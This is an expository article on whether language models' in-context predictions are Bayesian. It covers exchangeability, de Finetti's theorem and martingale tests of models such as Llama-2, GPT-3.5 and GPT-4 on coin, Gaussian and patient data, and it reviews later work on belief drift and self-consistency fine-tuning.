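# Are transformers' in-context predictions Bayesian? The empirical tests

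## What it means for in-context predictions to be Bayesian

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Most current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let the computation at each position draw on all earlier positions. Developers train the network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. The weights stay fixed after training, but the predictions still adapt to the prompt. Researchers call this adaptation in-context learning.

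*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt containing "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gives its highest probability to "Polish". The paper's explanation, now a popular one, is that the network in effect infers the latent task, meaning the hidden thing the examples have in common (here, a name and then a nationality), and predicts from that. In other prompts, the latent task could be the bias of a coin, the coefficients of a regression or the character of a speaker. Bayes' rule specifies how to infer a latent task from evidence, so experimenters can check the explanation's consequences with arithmetic.

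### One coin, fifty flips

Take a coin with an unknown probability of heads, θ. A forecaster starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of θ before any flips. Let it be uniform, so that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *h* heads in *n* flips, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each θ by $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$, the probability that a coin with that bias would have produced those flips, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior. To forecast the next flip, the forecaster averages θ over the posterior, which gives the posterior predictive distribution:

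$$P(\text{heads} \mid h \text{ heads in } n \text{ flips}) = \int_0^1 \theta \, p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \, d\theta = \frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

With 15 heads in 50 flips, the forecast is 16/52, or about 0.308. This is slightly above the observed 0.30 because the uniform prior acts like one extra head and one extra tail.

Now suppose the forecaster does not wait for flip 51 but makes one up, by sampling from this very forecast. With probability 16/52 the invented flip is heads, and the forecast rises to 17/53. With probability 36/52 it is tails, and the forecast falls to 16/53. On average it becomes

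$$\frac{16}{52}\cdot\frac{17}{53} + \frac{36}{52}\cdot\frac{16}{53} = \frac{16}{52}.$$

Invented flips carry no information about the coin, so the average forecast stays the same, even after a thousand of them.

Along any single imagined future, the forecast does move, and how far it moves reflects how unsure the forecaster is about θ. Someone who started from the same uniform prior and saw only 3 heads in 11 flips would forecast 4/13, the same as 16/52. But one more head would move that person's forecast to 5/14 (about 0.357), compared with 17/53 (about 0.321) for the person who saw fifty flips. A single forecast therefore can't distinguish the two people, but the way it changes with new flips can. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* to estimate how much uncertainty about θ a model's predictions imply. They base the estimate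 on many rollouts, which are continuations the model generates by feeding its own samples back into its context.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

The coin forecast depends only on the counts. Heads then tails leads to 2/4, and so does tails then heads. A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its items, which formally means that

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, z_{\sigma(n)})$$

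for every length *n* and every reordering σ. Under the uniform prior, any particular sequence with *h* heads and *t* tails has probability $h!\,t!/(h+t+1)!$, in whatever order they fall.

Exchangeability matters because of a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1929. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if its probabilities are an average over sources that each produce independent, identically distributed items:

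$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta) \, \pi(d\theta).$$

Anyone whose forecasts ignore order predicts exactly as if they had a prior π over hidden sources and updated it by Bayes' rule, even if they never wrote a prior down. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2022), in *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning*, point out that under mild technical conditions the forecasts determine that prior uniquely. Experimenters can therefore test a language model for Bayesian behavior without finding a prior inside it. The theorem requires exchangeability at every length, but experimenters can only check finite ones, so their tests can refute exchangeability but never fully establish it.

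The made-up flip leads to a second property. Forecasts satisfy the martingale property if, for all *n* and *k* above zero,

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n).$$

The right-hand side averages over everything that might happen in between, with probabilities taken from the forecaster's own predictions. For the coin, the forecast for flip 60 made after flip 50 is 16/52, the same as for flip 51. (A martingale, in probability theory, is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.)

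Every exchangeable sequence has this property. If order makes no difference, swapping item *n*+1 with item *n*+*k* changes no probabilities, so the two must have the same distribution given the first *n* items. A violation therefore rules out exchangeability, and with it every Bayesian model of independent draws from one hidden source. Falck and colleagues built their tests on this implication and found violations in several language models.

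The implication does not run the other way. Consider a forecaster who moves a tenth of the way toward each new flip, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0:

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,p + 0.1\,x.$$

Exponential smoothing multiplies the current forecast *p*, the probability of heads, by 0.9 and adds 0.1 if the next flip is heads. If that flip is drawn with probability *p* of heads, the expected new forecast is 0.9*p* + 0.1*p* = *p*, so the martingale property holds. But the order of the flips matters, because the latest flip counts for more than the one before it. Starting from 0.5, heads then tails takes the forecast to 0.55 and then 0.495, while tails then heads takes it to 0.45 and then 0.505. The sequence heads-tails-heads therefore has probability 0.1114 and tails-heads-heads 0.1136, although both contain two heads and one tail. Rollouts also don't resemble flips of a coin with a fixed bias.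 The weight on each new flip stays at 0.1 as data accumulates, so the forecast in each rollout ends up near 0 or near 1. From 0.5 the two endings are equally likely, so the average forecast stays at 0.5.

The smoothing rule lacks stationarity, which requires a pattern to have the same probability wherever in the sequence it starts. Under the rule, two heads in a row have probability 0.275 at flips one and two but 0.27725 at flips two and three. Berti and colleagues state that a sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is stationary and its forecasts satisfy the martingale property. So an experimenter who finds no martingale violation still has to shuffle the examples and see whether the predictions change.

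A Bayesian predictor can still fail both tests if the hidden source has memory. If rain tends to follow rain, a forecaster on a rainy day should give a higher chance of rain for tomorrow than for a day next month, and the order of past wet and dry days should affect the forecast. Ordinary text is full of such dependence, so Falck and colleagues stated in their prompts that the observations were independent draws from one distribution. Without such an instruction, a model could reasonably treat the numbers as an ordered series, and failing the tests would not show that it wasn't Bayesian.

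### Why training might produce Bayesian predictions

Nobody programs Bayes' rule into a transformer. The reason to expect Bayesian predictions anyway comes from the quantity that training minimizes, and Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the argument. Suppose each training sequence arises in two steps. A task θ comes up with probability π(θ), and that task then generates a sequence *x* with probability *P*(*x*|θ). The network never sees θ. It assigns the sequence a probability *q*(*x*), and its log loss is −log *q*(*x*), a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the tokens that occur. Averaged over tasks and sequences, the loss is

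$$\sum_\theta \pi(\theta) \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\,[-\log q(x)] = -\sum_x P(x) \log q(x) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q),$$

where $P(x) = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta) P(x \mid \theta)$ is the mixture of all the tasks. The entropy *H*(*P*) does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*P*‖*q*), a measure of how far *q* is from *P*, is never negative and reaches zero only when the two agree. So the best possible network reproduces the mixture, and its forecast for the next token is

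$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\; P(x_{t+1} \mid \theta, x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

the posterior predictive distribution. The prior in this formula is simply the frequency of each task in the training data.

Curve fitting can produce the same predictions as probabilistic inference because, as Ortega and colleagues put it, the training data are "Bayes-filtered". Among all training sequences that begin in a certain way, the next tokens already follow the posterior predictive distribution, so a network that fits those tokens well has learned the Bayesian prediction without anyone computing a posterior. To illustrate this, they trained a small recurrent network (one that carries a memory state from token to token) on sequences of ten coin flips, and its memory states formed much the same lattice as a table of head and tail counts would. Mikulik, Delétang and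 colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, then tested the claim on a range of prediction tasks and on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like exact Bayesian ones, and each kind could approximately simulate the internal states of the other.

Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language. In their model, the writer of each training document first picks a latent concept, which governs a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. To predict well over a whole document, a network has to infer the concept. Biographies go from name to nationality to occupation, whereas a prompt made of separate examples can jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The main theorem shows that inference can still succeed despite such unnatural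 joins. Each example multiplies the odds against a wrong concept, and as long as the information in an example outweighs the error from the joins, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The top prediction then converges to the best answer under the right concept.

This proof concerns an ideal predictor, since it assumes that the language model fits its training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt is among those in training. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, GINC. They found in-context learning in both transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and accuracy rose as the examples became longer or more numerous. In-context learning depended on the latent concepts in the training data. Two results went beyond the theory. Larger models learned better in context even when their training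 loss was no lower, and accuracy depended on the order of the examples. The order effect is only weak evidence against Bayesian inference, because a mixture of hidden Markov models is not exchangeable and exact inference under it can itself depend on order.

What happens with finite training data is the subject of Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, a theory they first released in October 2025. They consider prompts of input–output pairs from a mixture of regression problems and split the expected error into two parts:

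$$\text{risk} = \text{Bayes gap} + \text{posterior variance}.$$

The posterior variance is what even the ideal predictor gets wrong, because a few examples leave the task uncertain. Doubt about which family of tasks is in play vanishes exponentially fast with more examples, after which only the difficulty of the task itself remains. The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained network and the ideal predictor. Up to logarithmic factors they bound it by

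$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where *N* is the number of training prompts, *p* the number of examples in each, *m* the number of features the network learns, *d* the dimension of one example and α a measure of smoothness. More prompts shrink the last two terms. Only more features shrink the first, and they make the second larger.

"Provably" in the title applies to a narrow class of networks. The transformer in the theorem has uniform attention, which averages over the examples with equal weights, so their order cannot affect the prediction. It therefore has by design the invariance that martingale and reordering tests check for in real models. The theory also assumes squared loss, bounded functions, independent examples, and training that finds the best weights in the class. When the test inputs follow a different distribution from the training inputs, the bound on the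 Bayes gap gains a term proportional to the distance between the two distributions.

The general log-loss argument needs fewer assumptions, but they are demanding. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions: some setting of the weights must produce the Bayesian predictor (realizability), and training must find that setting (convergence). *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes this limiting case as sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimization.

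Capacity matters in practice. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested transformers on sequences in which each label stood for a hidden pair of symbols, and the pairing changed from sequence to sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor did 0.0378 bits per token worse than a predictor that knew the source. Two-layer transformers did 0.1430 and 0.1335 bits worse, close to the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing. Eight-layer transformers with four times as much training data did only about 0.040 bits worse.

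The argument also does not constrain predictions on inputs that training did not cover. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a pretrained transformer that came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator under its training prior. On contexts longer than those in training, its behavior instead matched an altered posterior, which weights the evidence differently from Bayes' rule. For commercial language models, the ideal predictor cannot be computed for comparison, because nobody can write down the mixture of tasks behind internet text. Developers also train these models further with methods other than next-token prediction on that text, and the argument does not apply to those methods.

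### Three senses of "Bayesian"

Researchers who call in-context learning Bayesian may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Sense (a) is coherence, which means that the model predicts as if it had *some* prior over independent, identically distributed sources. Exchangeability and the martingale property are tests of this. Coherence is demanding, but a coherent model can still forecast very poorly. For example, someone who gives heads a probability of 0.9 after any evidence is coherent, because their predictions follow from a prior that puts all its weight on one bias.

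Sense (b) is optimality for the actual training distribution. The predictions must match the posterior predictive distribution under the prior that generated the training data. Testing this requires knowing that prior, so in practice experimenters use small transformers and synthetic tasks. Feder and Urbanke trained one two-layer transformer on coins whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases. After 15 heads in 50 flips, an exact Bayesian forecaster with the uniform prior gives the next flip a 0.308 probability of heads. Under the two-point prior, the odds favor 0.2 over 0.8 by 4²⁰, about a trillion to one, so the forecast is 0.2. Both forecasts are coherent, but each is optimal only for its own training distribution. On coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the transformer trained on those coins had a total log loss 2.293 bits lower over 256 predictions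 than the other transformer. The gap between the exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, which matches within the margin of error.

That is strong evidence for sense (b) in a simple setting, and Aswadi and colleagues add to it with a different test. They trained a transformer on coins with a uniform prior over their bias and measured the frequency of ones in its rollouts. The distribution of these frequencies was close to the uniform prior when the prompt was empty and close to the exact posterior after 5 ones and 27 zeros.

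A predictor that is optimal for the training distribution can be inaccurate elsewhere. Feder and Urbanke shuffled the labels of a source in a way that neither predictor knew about. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor still lost 2.299 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the source, and the transformer reproduced its mistakes, losing 2.309 more. It is also not always clear which prior should count as the training prior. A network trained on a limited set of tasks might predict as if only those tasks existed, or as if any task from the distribution they were drawn from were possible. According to the review of theory in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026), experiments indicate that task diversity determines which of these the network does.

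Sense (b) implies sense (a) when the training sources are independent and identically distributed. With sources that have memory, such as Markov chains, the optimal predictor depends on the order of the observations, so it correctly fails the tests for (a).

Sense (c) is descriptive. A researcher writes down a Bayesian model with adjustable parameters, fits it to a language model's behavior, and finds that it describes or predicts that behavior well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, do this for a concept *c*, such as a personality, against its complement *c*′:

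$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, and the second is the evidence from the prompt *x*. In the fitted model, the evidence from *N* examples grows in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$, which is slower than *N*. With two fixed hypotheses and independent examples, exact Bayesian evidence would on average grow in proportion to *N*. So a good fit supports (c), but the fitted exponent, taken at face value, is evidence against (a). Claim (c) is the easiest of the three to satisfy because free parameters can let the model fit a good deal of non-Bayesian behavior. The value of (c) depends on whether the fitted model also predicts behavior it was not fitted to.

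### When the latent task is a character

Language models learn from human writing to continue text in the voices of many people and fictional figures, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls personas. A persona-inference model describes a language model's behavior as Bayesian inference about which persona is speaking. Pretraining supplies the prior over personas, the prompt supplies evidence, and the prediction is a mixture of what each persona would say, weighted by the posterior. Marks and colleagues reason similarly about further training, treating each training reply as evidence about the Assistant's character, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If the inference is exact, the probability of each persona must stay the same on average while the model extends a conversation with its own samples, as is true of any Bayesian posterior, whether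 or not the data are exchangeable. A systematic drift in character over a long conversation would then have to come from the user's side. Pieces of evidence that are independent given the persona would also have the same combined effect in any order. If the inference is Bayesian only in sense (c), neither consequence follows, and a prediction about how an assistant will behave is only as reliable as a fitted curve extended beyond the data it was fitted to.

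## Martingale tests of language models

Falck and colleagues tested the martingale property in language models from 2023, using coin flips, normally distributed numbers and patient records. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their evidence bears on sense (a), coherence, and even there its strength depends on how much a rational reader would trust the prompt's description of the data.

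### What a violation looks like

Suppose a forecaster starts from the uniform prior of the coin example but exaggerates its forecasts. At each step it computes the Bayesian odds of heads, squares them, and converts the result to a probability. After one head, the Bayesian odds are 2 to 1, so the squared odds are 4 to 1 and the forecast is 0.8.

Now the forecaster makes up a flip from that forecast. With probability 0.8 the flip is heads, the Bayesian odds become 3 to 1, the squared odds 9 to 1, and the forecast 0.9. With probability 0.2 it is tails, the odds are even, and the forecast is 0.5. On average the new forecast is

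$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82.$$

A second invented flip takes the average to 0.833. Nobody has tossed the coin again, yet the forecaster has grown more confident of heads.

This forecaster's predictions depend only on the numbers of heads and tails so far. An experimenter who shuffled the observed flips would therefore find nothing wrong. The fault appears only in what the forecaster generates: after the first head, it gives heads-then-tails a probability of 0.08 and tails-then-heads 0.10. (Exponential smoothing is the reverse case, since it fails only the shuffling test.)

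The drift also becomes harder to detect as data accumulate. After 15 heads in 50 flips, the exaggerating forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.165, and one invented flip moves the average prediction by about 0.003. Detecting a drift that small takes many rollouts, and longer rollouts help because the drift adds up over more flips.

### The procedure

For the coin experiment, Falck and colleagues wrote a prompt stating that the flips were independent and identically distributed with an unknown probability of a 1, followed by *n* observed flips written as ones and zeros. The language model continued the list for *m* more flips, and they repeated this to get *J* = 200 rollouts. They reordered the observed flips for each rollout so that one number could summarize a setting even if the model was sensitive to order. They discarded rollouts with outlying averages because a model sometimes stops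 doing the task, and a few such rollouts could determine the result.

The first statistic measures drift of the mean. It compares the first half of each rollout with the second half:

$$T_{1,g} = \frac{2}{Jm} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \left[ g\big(z^{(j)}_{n+i}\big) - g\big(z^{(j)}_{n+i+m/2}\big) \right].$$

Here $z^{(j)}_{n+i}$ is the *i*-th invented item in rollout *j*. For coin flips, $g(z) = z$, so the statistic is the share of heads in the first half minus the share in the second. For continuous data, the experiments also used $g(z) = z^2$, which detects changes in spread.

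The second measures drift of correlations. With $x_{j,i}$ as shorthand for the *i*-th invented item in rollout *j*, it is

$$T_{2,k} = \frac{1}{Jm} \sum_{i,\,j} x_{j,i}\,\big(x_{j,i+1} - x_{j,i+k}\big),$$

where *i* runs from 1 to *m* − *k* − 1 in every rollout. It compares each item's tie to the next item with its tie to the item *k* places later.

For a Bayesian forecaster, future flips of one coin are correlated because each gives information about the same θ. After 15 heads in 50 flips, the forecaster with the uniform prior assigns a probability of 0.0987 to two future flips both being heads, whether they are adjacent or forty places apart. This is slightly more than 0.308 squared, the probability if the flips were independent. If a model tends to repeat its last symbol, its neighboring flips are more strongly correlated than distant ones, which makes $T_{2,k}$ positive.

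For an exchangeable forecaster, both statistics are zero on average, whatever the prior. With only 200 rollouts they will differ from zero by chance, so a reference Bayesian model is used to estimate how large those differences are. For coins, the reference model was the forecaster with the uniform prior. The experimenters generated 300 sets of rollouts from it, computed the statistics for each set, and took the range that held 95% of the values. A language model failed the check if its statistic fell outside that range.

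A transformer's design doesn't enforce the martingale property, so they also estimated how large an error would be harmless. The implied uncertainty about θ stays consistent only if the error is small compared with the posterior variance of θ, which shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Their plots therefore include a tolerance band of width 0.1/*n*, or 0.002 for fifty flips.

The third statistic concerns how uncertainty falls as data accumulate. The experimenters estimated θ separately from each rollout (for a coin, the estimate is the share of heads) and took the interquartile range of the estimates:

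$$T_3 = Q_{0.75}\big(\hat\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \hat\theta^{(J)}\big) - Q_{0.25}\big(\hat\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \hat\theta^{(J)}\big).$$

A forecaster who is unsure of θ produces rollouts that differ from each other, so $T_3$ is large. Under ordinary Bayesian learning, $T_3$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided the rollouts get longer as the number of observations $n$ grows, so four times as many observations should halve it.

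### Coins, Gaussians and patients

The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and a small and a large version of GPT-3, all released between 2020 and 2023. The main results for the first two statistics follow.

| Data | Observations | Rollout length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin (θ = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) | 50 | 25 | Mostly passes; GPT-4 failed at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Coin (θ = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) | 50 | 100 | More frequent failures |
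| Coin | 100 | 1,000 | Llama-2 and Mistral drifted steadily toward 1 |
| Gaussian (mean −1, variance 1) | 100 | 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 failed |
| Fever and disease | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

The short coin rollouts are the best evidence for coherence. With 20, 50 or 100 observed flips and rollouts half that length, every model except the small GPT-3 generally satisfied the martingale property, though GPT-4 had some failures. The small GPT-3 is known to be poor at in-context learning, so its failure served as a check that the task was not trivial. Replacing the digits with words such as "tiger" and "hedgehog" made no important difference.

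Failures became more common in rollouts twice the length of the observed data, and were severe in rollouts ten times the length. In the longest rollouts, the share of ones kept rising from the first half to the second. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination" because a model changes its predictions by querying itself.

The Gaussian task is harder for a language model because a number such as −1.3 takes several tokens. Most models failed it even with short rollouts when the mean was −1 or 1, although they often seemed to pass when it was 0. GPT-3.5 passed the drift checks at −1, but the numbers it generated varied too little. Their variance was 0.711 (95% confidence interval 0.680 to 0.742), while the prompt gave the variance as 1. A Bayesian who accepts the stated variance must forecast a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to it. A Bayesian who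 doubts it could estimate the variance from the 100 observations, and would typically get a value within about 0.14 of 1.

In the third task, each record stated in words whether a patient had a fever and a certain disease. The disease affected 30% of patients without a fever and 70% of those with one. The experimenters split each rollout by fever status and treated the two groups as separate coins. The sizes in the table come from their main text, but their appendix gives 100 records and rollouts of 50. GPT-4 was tested only on this task and in the smaller coin experiments. Its interface labeled the user's text and the model's own, which would have let the model tell the data from the rollout. To avoid this, the experimenters moved each sample into the user's part and called the model again, at a high cost.

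GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall, and they were the only models tested that their developer had trained further to follow instructions. GPT-3.5 also did worse than the large GPT-3, which is otherwise fairly similar. This further training may therefore contribute to the violations, but two models from one company are not enough to isolate the cause. The experimenters also fine-tuned the small GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It then came closer to the martingale property but still did not pass every check. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) attributes such violations to positional encodings, which represent each token's position in the transformer's input.

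### How fast uncertainty shrinks

For the third statistic, Falck and colleagues used a fair coin with rollouts half as long as the data, the one setting in which all the models roughly passed the first two checks. They compared the models with the ordinary Bayesian posterior and with two fractional posteriors, which raise the probability of the data to a power α:

$$p_\alpha(\theta \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto \pi(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta)^{\alpha}.$$

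A forecaster with α = ½ counts fifty flips as twenty-five. It stays too uncertain, but only by a roughly constant factor once *n* is large, so its uncertainty still falls at the normal rate. This comparison sets an easier standard for the language models, since their uncertainty only has to shrink at that rate, even if its size is wrong.

Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 did not meet even that standard, since their spread shrank more slowly than the Bayesian one. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations. A constant discount on the evidence cannot produce this combination, because it would make a model consistently too unsure or consistently too sure, whatever the sample size. The large GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate and also adhered best to the martingale property on coins. However, individual runs of the large GPT-3 often fell outside the reference model's range,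 a deviation partly hidden by the median.

### Does a Bayesian have to pass?

A critic can object that these tests assume too much. Every autoregressive model (one that generates a sequence item by item) assigns each whole sequence a probability equal to the product of its successive forecasts. Each forecast is then exactly the conditional probability that this joint distribution implies. In that sense every such model is coherent, even the squared-odds forecaster. Its forecasts imply that the second flip will be heads with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.82, which would be reasonable if somebody were gradually tampering with the coin.

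This automatic consistency produces a different martingale, which is easy to confuse with the property under test. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, define the prediction error at each step as the sampled token, coded as 1 for that token and 0 for all others, minus the model's probabilities. They prove that the running sum of these errors is a martingale for any model that samples from its own forecasts. For the squared-odds forecaster after one head, the error is 0.2 with probability 0.8 and −0.8 with probability 0.2, which averages to zero, but the forecast still drifts on average from 0.8 to 0.82. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed their formulas in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Their theorem would hold even for a model with absurd forecasts, so it is not evidence of Bayesian inference about a latent task.

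The objection's second half concerns exchangeability. Suppose a Bayesian gives probability 0.8 to a fair coin with independent flips and 0.2 to a process that repeats its last outcome nine times out of ten. After one head, the forecast for the second flip is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58,$$

while the forecast for the third is 0.564, and for distant flips it approaches 0.5. Like the rain forecaster, this one applies Bayes' rule without error and still fails the martingale test. Aswadi and colleagues describe the symmetry that such a forecaster does respect. Two sequences must have equal probability if they begin with the same symbol and contain the same transitions equally often. So 0010 and 0100 must match, while 0001 may differ. They know of no equivalent of the martingale tests for sequences with this weaker symmetry.

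The prompts stated that the draws were independent, but for an ideal predictor of internet text, that statement is only evidence about what comes next. People who write out "random" flips by hand tend to leave patterns in them, and a page can change subject halfway. Falck and colleagues note that if a model has some small probability *p* of leaving the intended task at each step, the chance that it has left at least once within *m* steps is $1-(1-p)^m$. With *p* = 0.01, that is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. They gave this as a reason to rely on short rollouts. It also makes the failures on long coin rollouts, taken alone, weak evidence against the model being a Bayesian predictor that assigns probability to several kinds of source.

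Their main defense is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which addresses the separate worry that a language model might be Bayesian but with a different prior from the reference model's. The theorem applies to independent draws from a well-behaved family of distributions, and to any prior that is smooth and positive around the true parameter. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centered on the best-fitting value. For a coin, its variance is close to θ(1−θ)/*n*, whichever such prior is used.

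In the coin experiment, Falck and colleagues compared a uniform prior with Beta(1, 11), which heavily favors tails. After 15 heads in 50 flips, the forecast probability of heads is 0.308 under the uniform prior and 0.258 under the other. The confidence intervals for the test statistics differed by only about 0.0001, because the statistics measure drift in the forecast, not its level. The theorem does not cover a prior concentrated almost entirely on one value. Falck and colleagues argue informally that such a prior would not explain GPT-3.5's results either, because only a strong prior near the truth could explain its narrow spread on small samples, and that prior could not produce its unusually wide spread on large ones.

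This reply works against other priors over θ, but it does not answer the objection about exchangeability, because the theorem assumes that the draws are independent given θ. The theorem therefore does not apply to the Bayesian who suspects a sticky process, however much data arrive.

The remaining results are still useful. In one of the paper's examples, 50 of 100 patients in a clinical trial have reported results and a language model fills in the rest. The trial's design guarantees that the order of patients is irrelevant. If the model's forecasts drift, the prediction for a patient depends on whether the analyst fills in that patient first or last, which is an error whatever its cause. The tests also show that these models, when told plainly that the data are independent draws, did not in general predict as if that were true. This is evidence against sense (a) for such prompts, most clearly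 on the Gaussian task, where short rollouts sufficed. It is only weak evidence about sense (b), since the optimal predictor for internet text need not pass the tests, and a fitted model in sense (c) could include the drift as one of its parameters.

### Tests on newer models

One way around the objection is to track a belief about a single fixed proposition, such as whether a certain candidate will win, because the martingale property of a posterior does not depend on exchangeability. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this to the written reasoning of GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. The questions came from forecasting sites, from a forum where people invite others to change their views, and from decisions on conference papers. A second language model, acting as judge, read the text and rated the probability it expressed,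 from 0 to 1, at successive points. The score is the slope β₁ in the regression

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \text{error}.$$

A Bayesian forecaster's slope is zero. The squared-odds forecaster's prediction moves on average from 0.8 to 0.82 after a head and from 0.2 to 0.18 after a tail, so its slope is about 0.067.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive slopes, so the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The slopes averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the opinion forum. On the forecasting questions, setups with larger scores also made less accurate predictions. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

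Random errors by the judge are an unlikely explanation, since noise in the first rating would push the slope below zero. Systematic errors are more worrying. If a model words its opening remarks cautiously and its conclusions firmly, the judge's ratings would become more extreme even if the model's underlying probabilities had not changed. The judge's ratings correlated with those of two human raters, at 0.88 and 0.72, but the human raters might respond to wording in the same way.

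Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoided a judge by using multiple-choice questions, for which the network's output gives the exact probability of each option. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, to answer the same question repeatedly in one long list, drawing each answer independently from its own probabilities. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports a similar pattern in transformers trained on synthetic data to imitate Bayesian prediction, whose forecasts narrow slightly for a few steps and then settle.

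A drift that fades may be harmless for some purposes. For example, we can obtain a posterior from a model's rollouts as long as the forecasts in each rollout converge. Aswadi and colleagues review several conditions for convergence that are weaker than the martingale property. One is that the expected drifts at successive steps have a finite sum. Drifts that shrink like 1/*n*² meet this condition, but drifts that shrink like 1/*n* can fail it.

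But stable averages do not show that the drift has gone. If half of a model's rollouts read A, B, A, B and the other half B, A, B, A, the average probability of A is one half at every position. Yet after an A, the model gives probability 1 to B as the next answer and to A as the one after that, so its forecasts for the next two answers disagree completely. The martingale property has to hold after each history, and averaging over histories can hide opposite violations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient, and they explicitly forbid such cycles in their prompt for a second model, OLMo-3-7B. For their main comparisons, they used a stricter measure, the distance between the next-answer forecast and the forecast several answers ahead, both computed after the same history. They sampled these histories from the most likely ones, up to eight answers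 long.

They found two ways to reduce the drift. The first is to put seed answers in the prompt, which they obtain by asking the question in the ordinary way several times. The second is to fine-tune the model with a self-consistency loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = \mathbb{E}_{k_1 < k_2}\Big[ H\big(\hat p^{(k_2)}, \hat p^{(k_1)}\big) \Big],$$

where $\hat p^{(k)}$ is the forecast for the answer *k* steps ahead, averaged over rollouts, and *H* is the cross-entropy, which penalizes the earlier forecast for differing from the later one. Training holds the later forecast fixed and moves the earlier one toward it, over horizons of up to six answers. Both methods reduced the drift, and the combination worked best. Their effects on 200 CommonsenseQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B show what the stable state is worth:

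| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single question | 78.0% | 0.107 | 3.04 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 1.52 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 0.79 |

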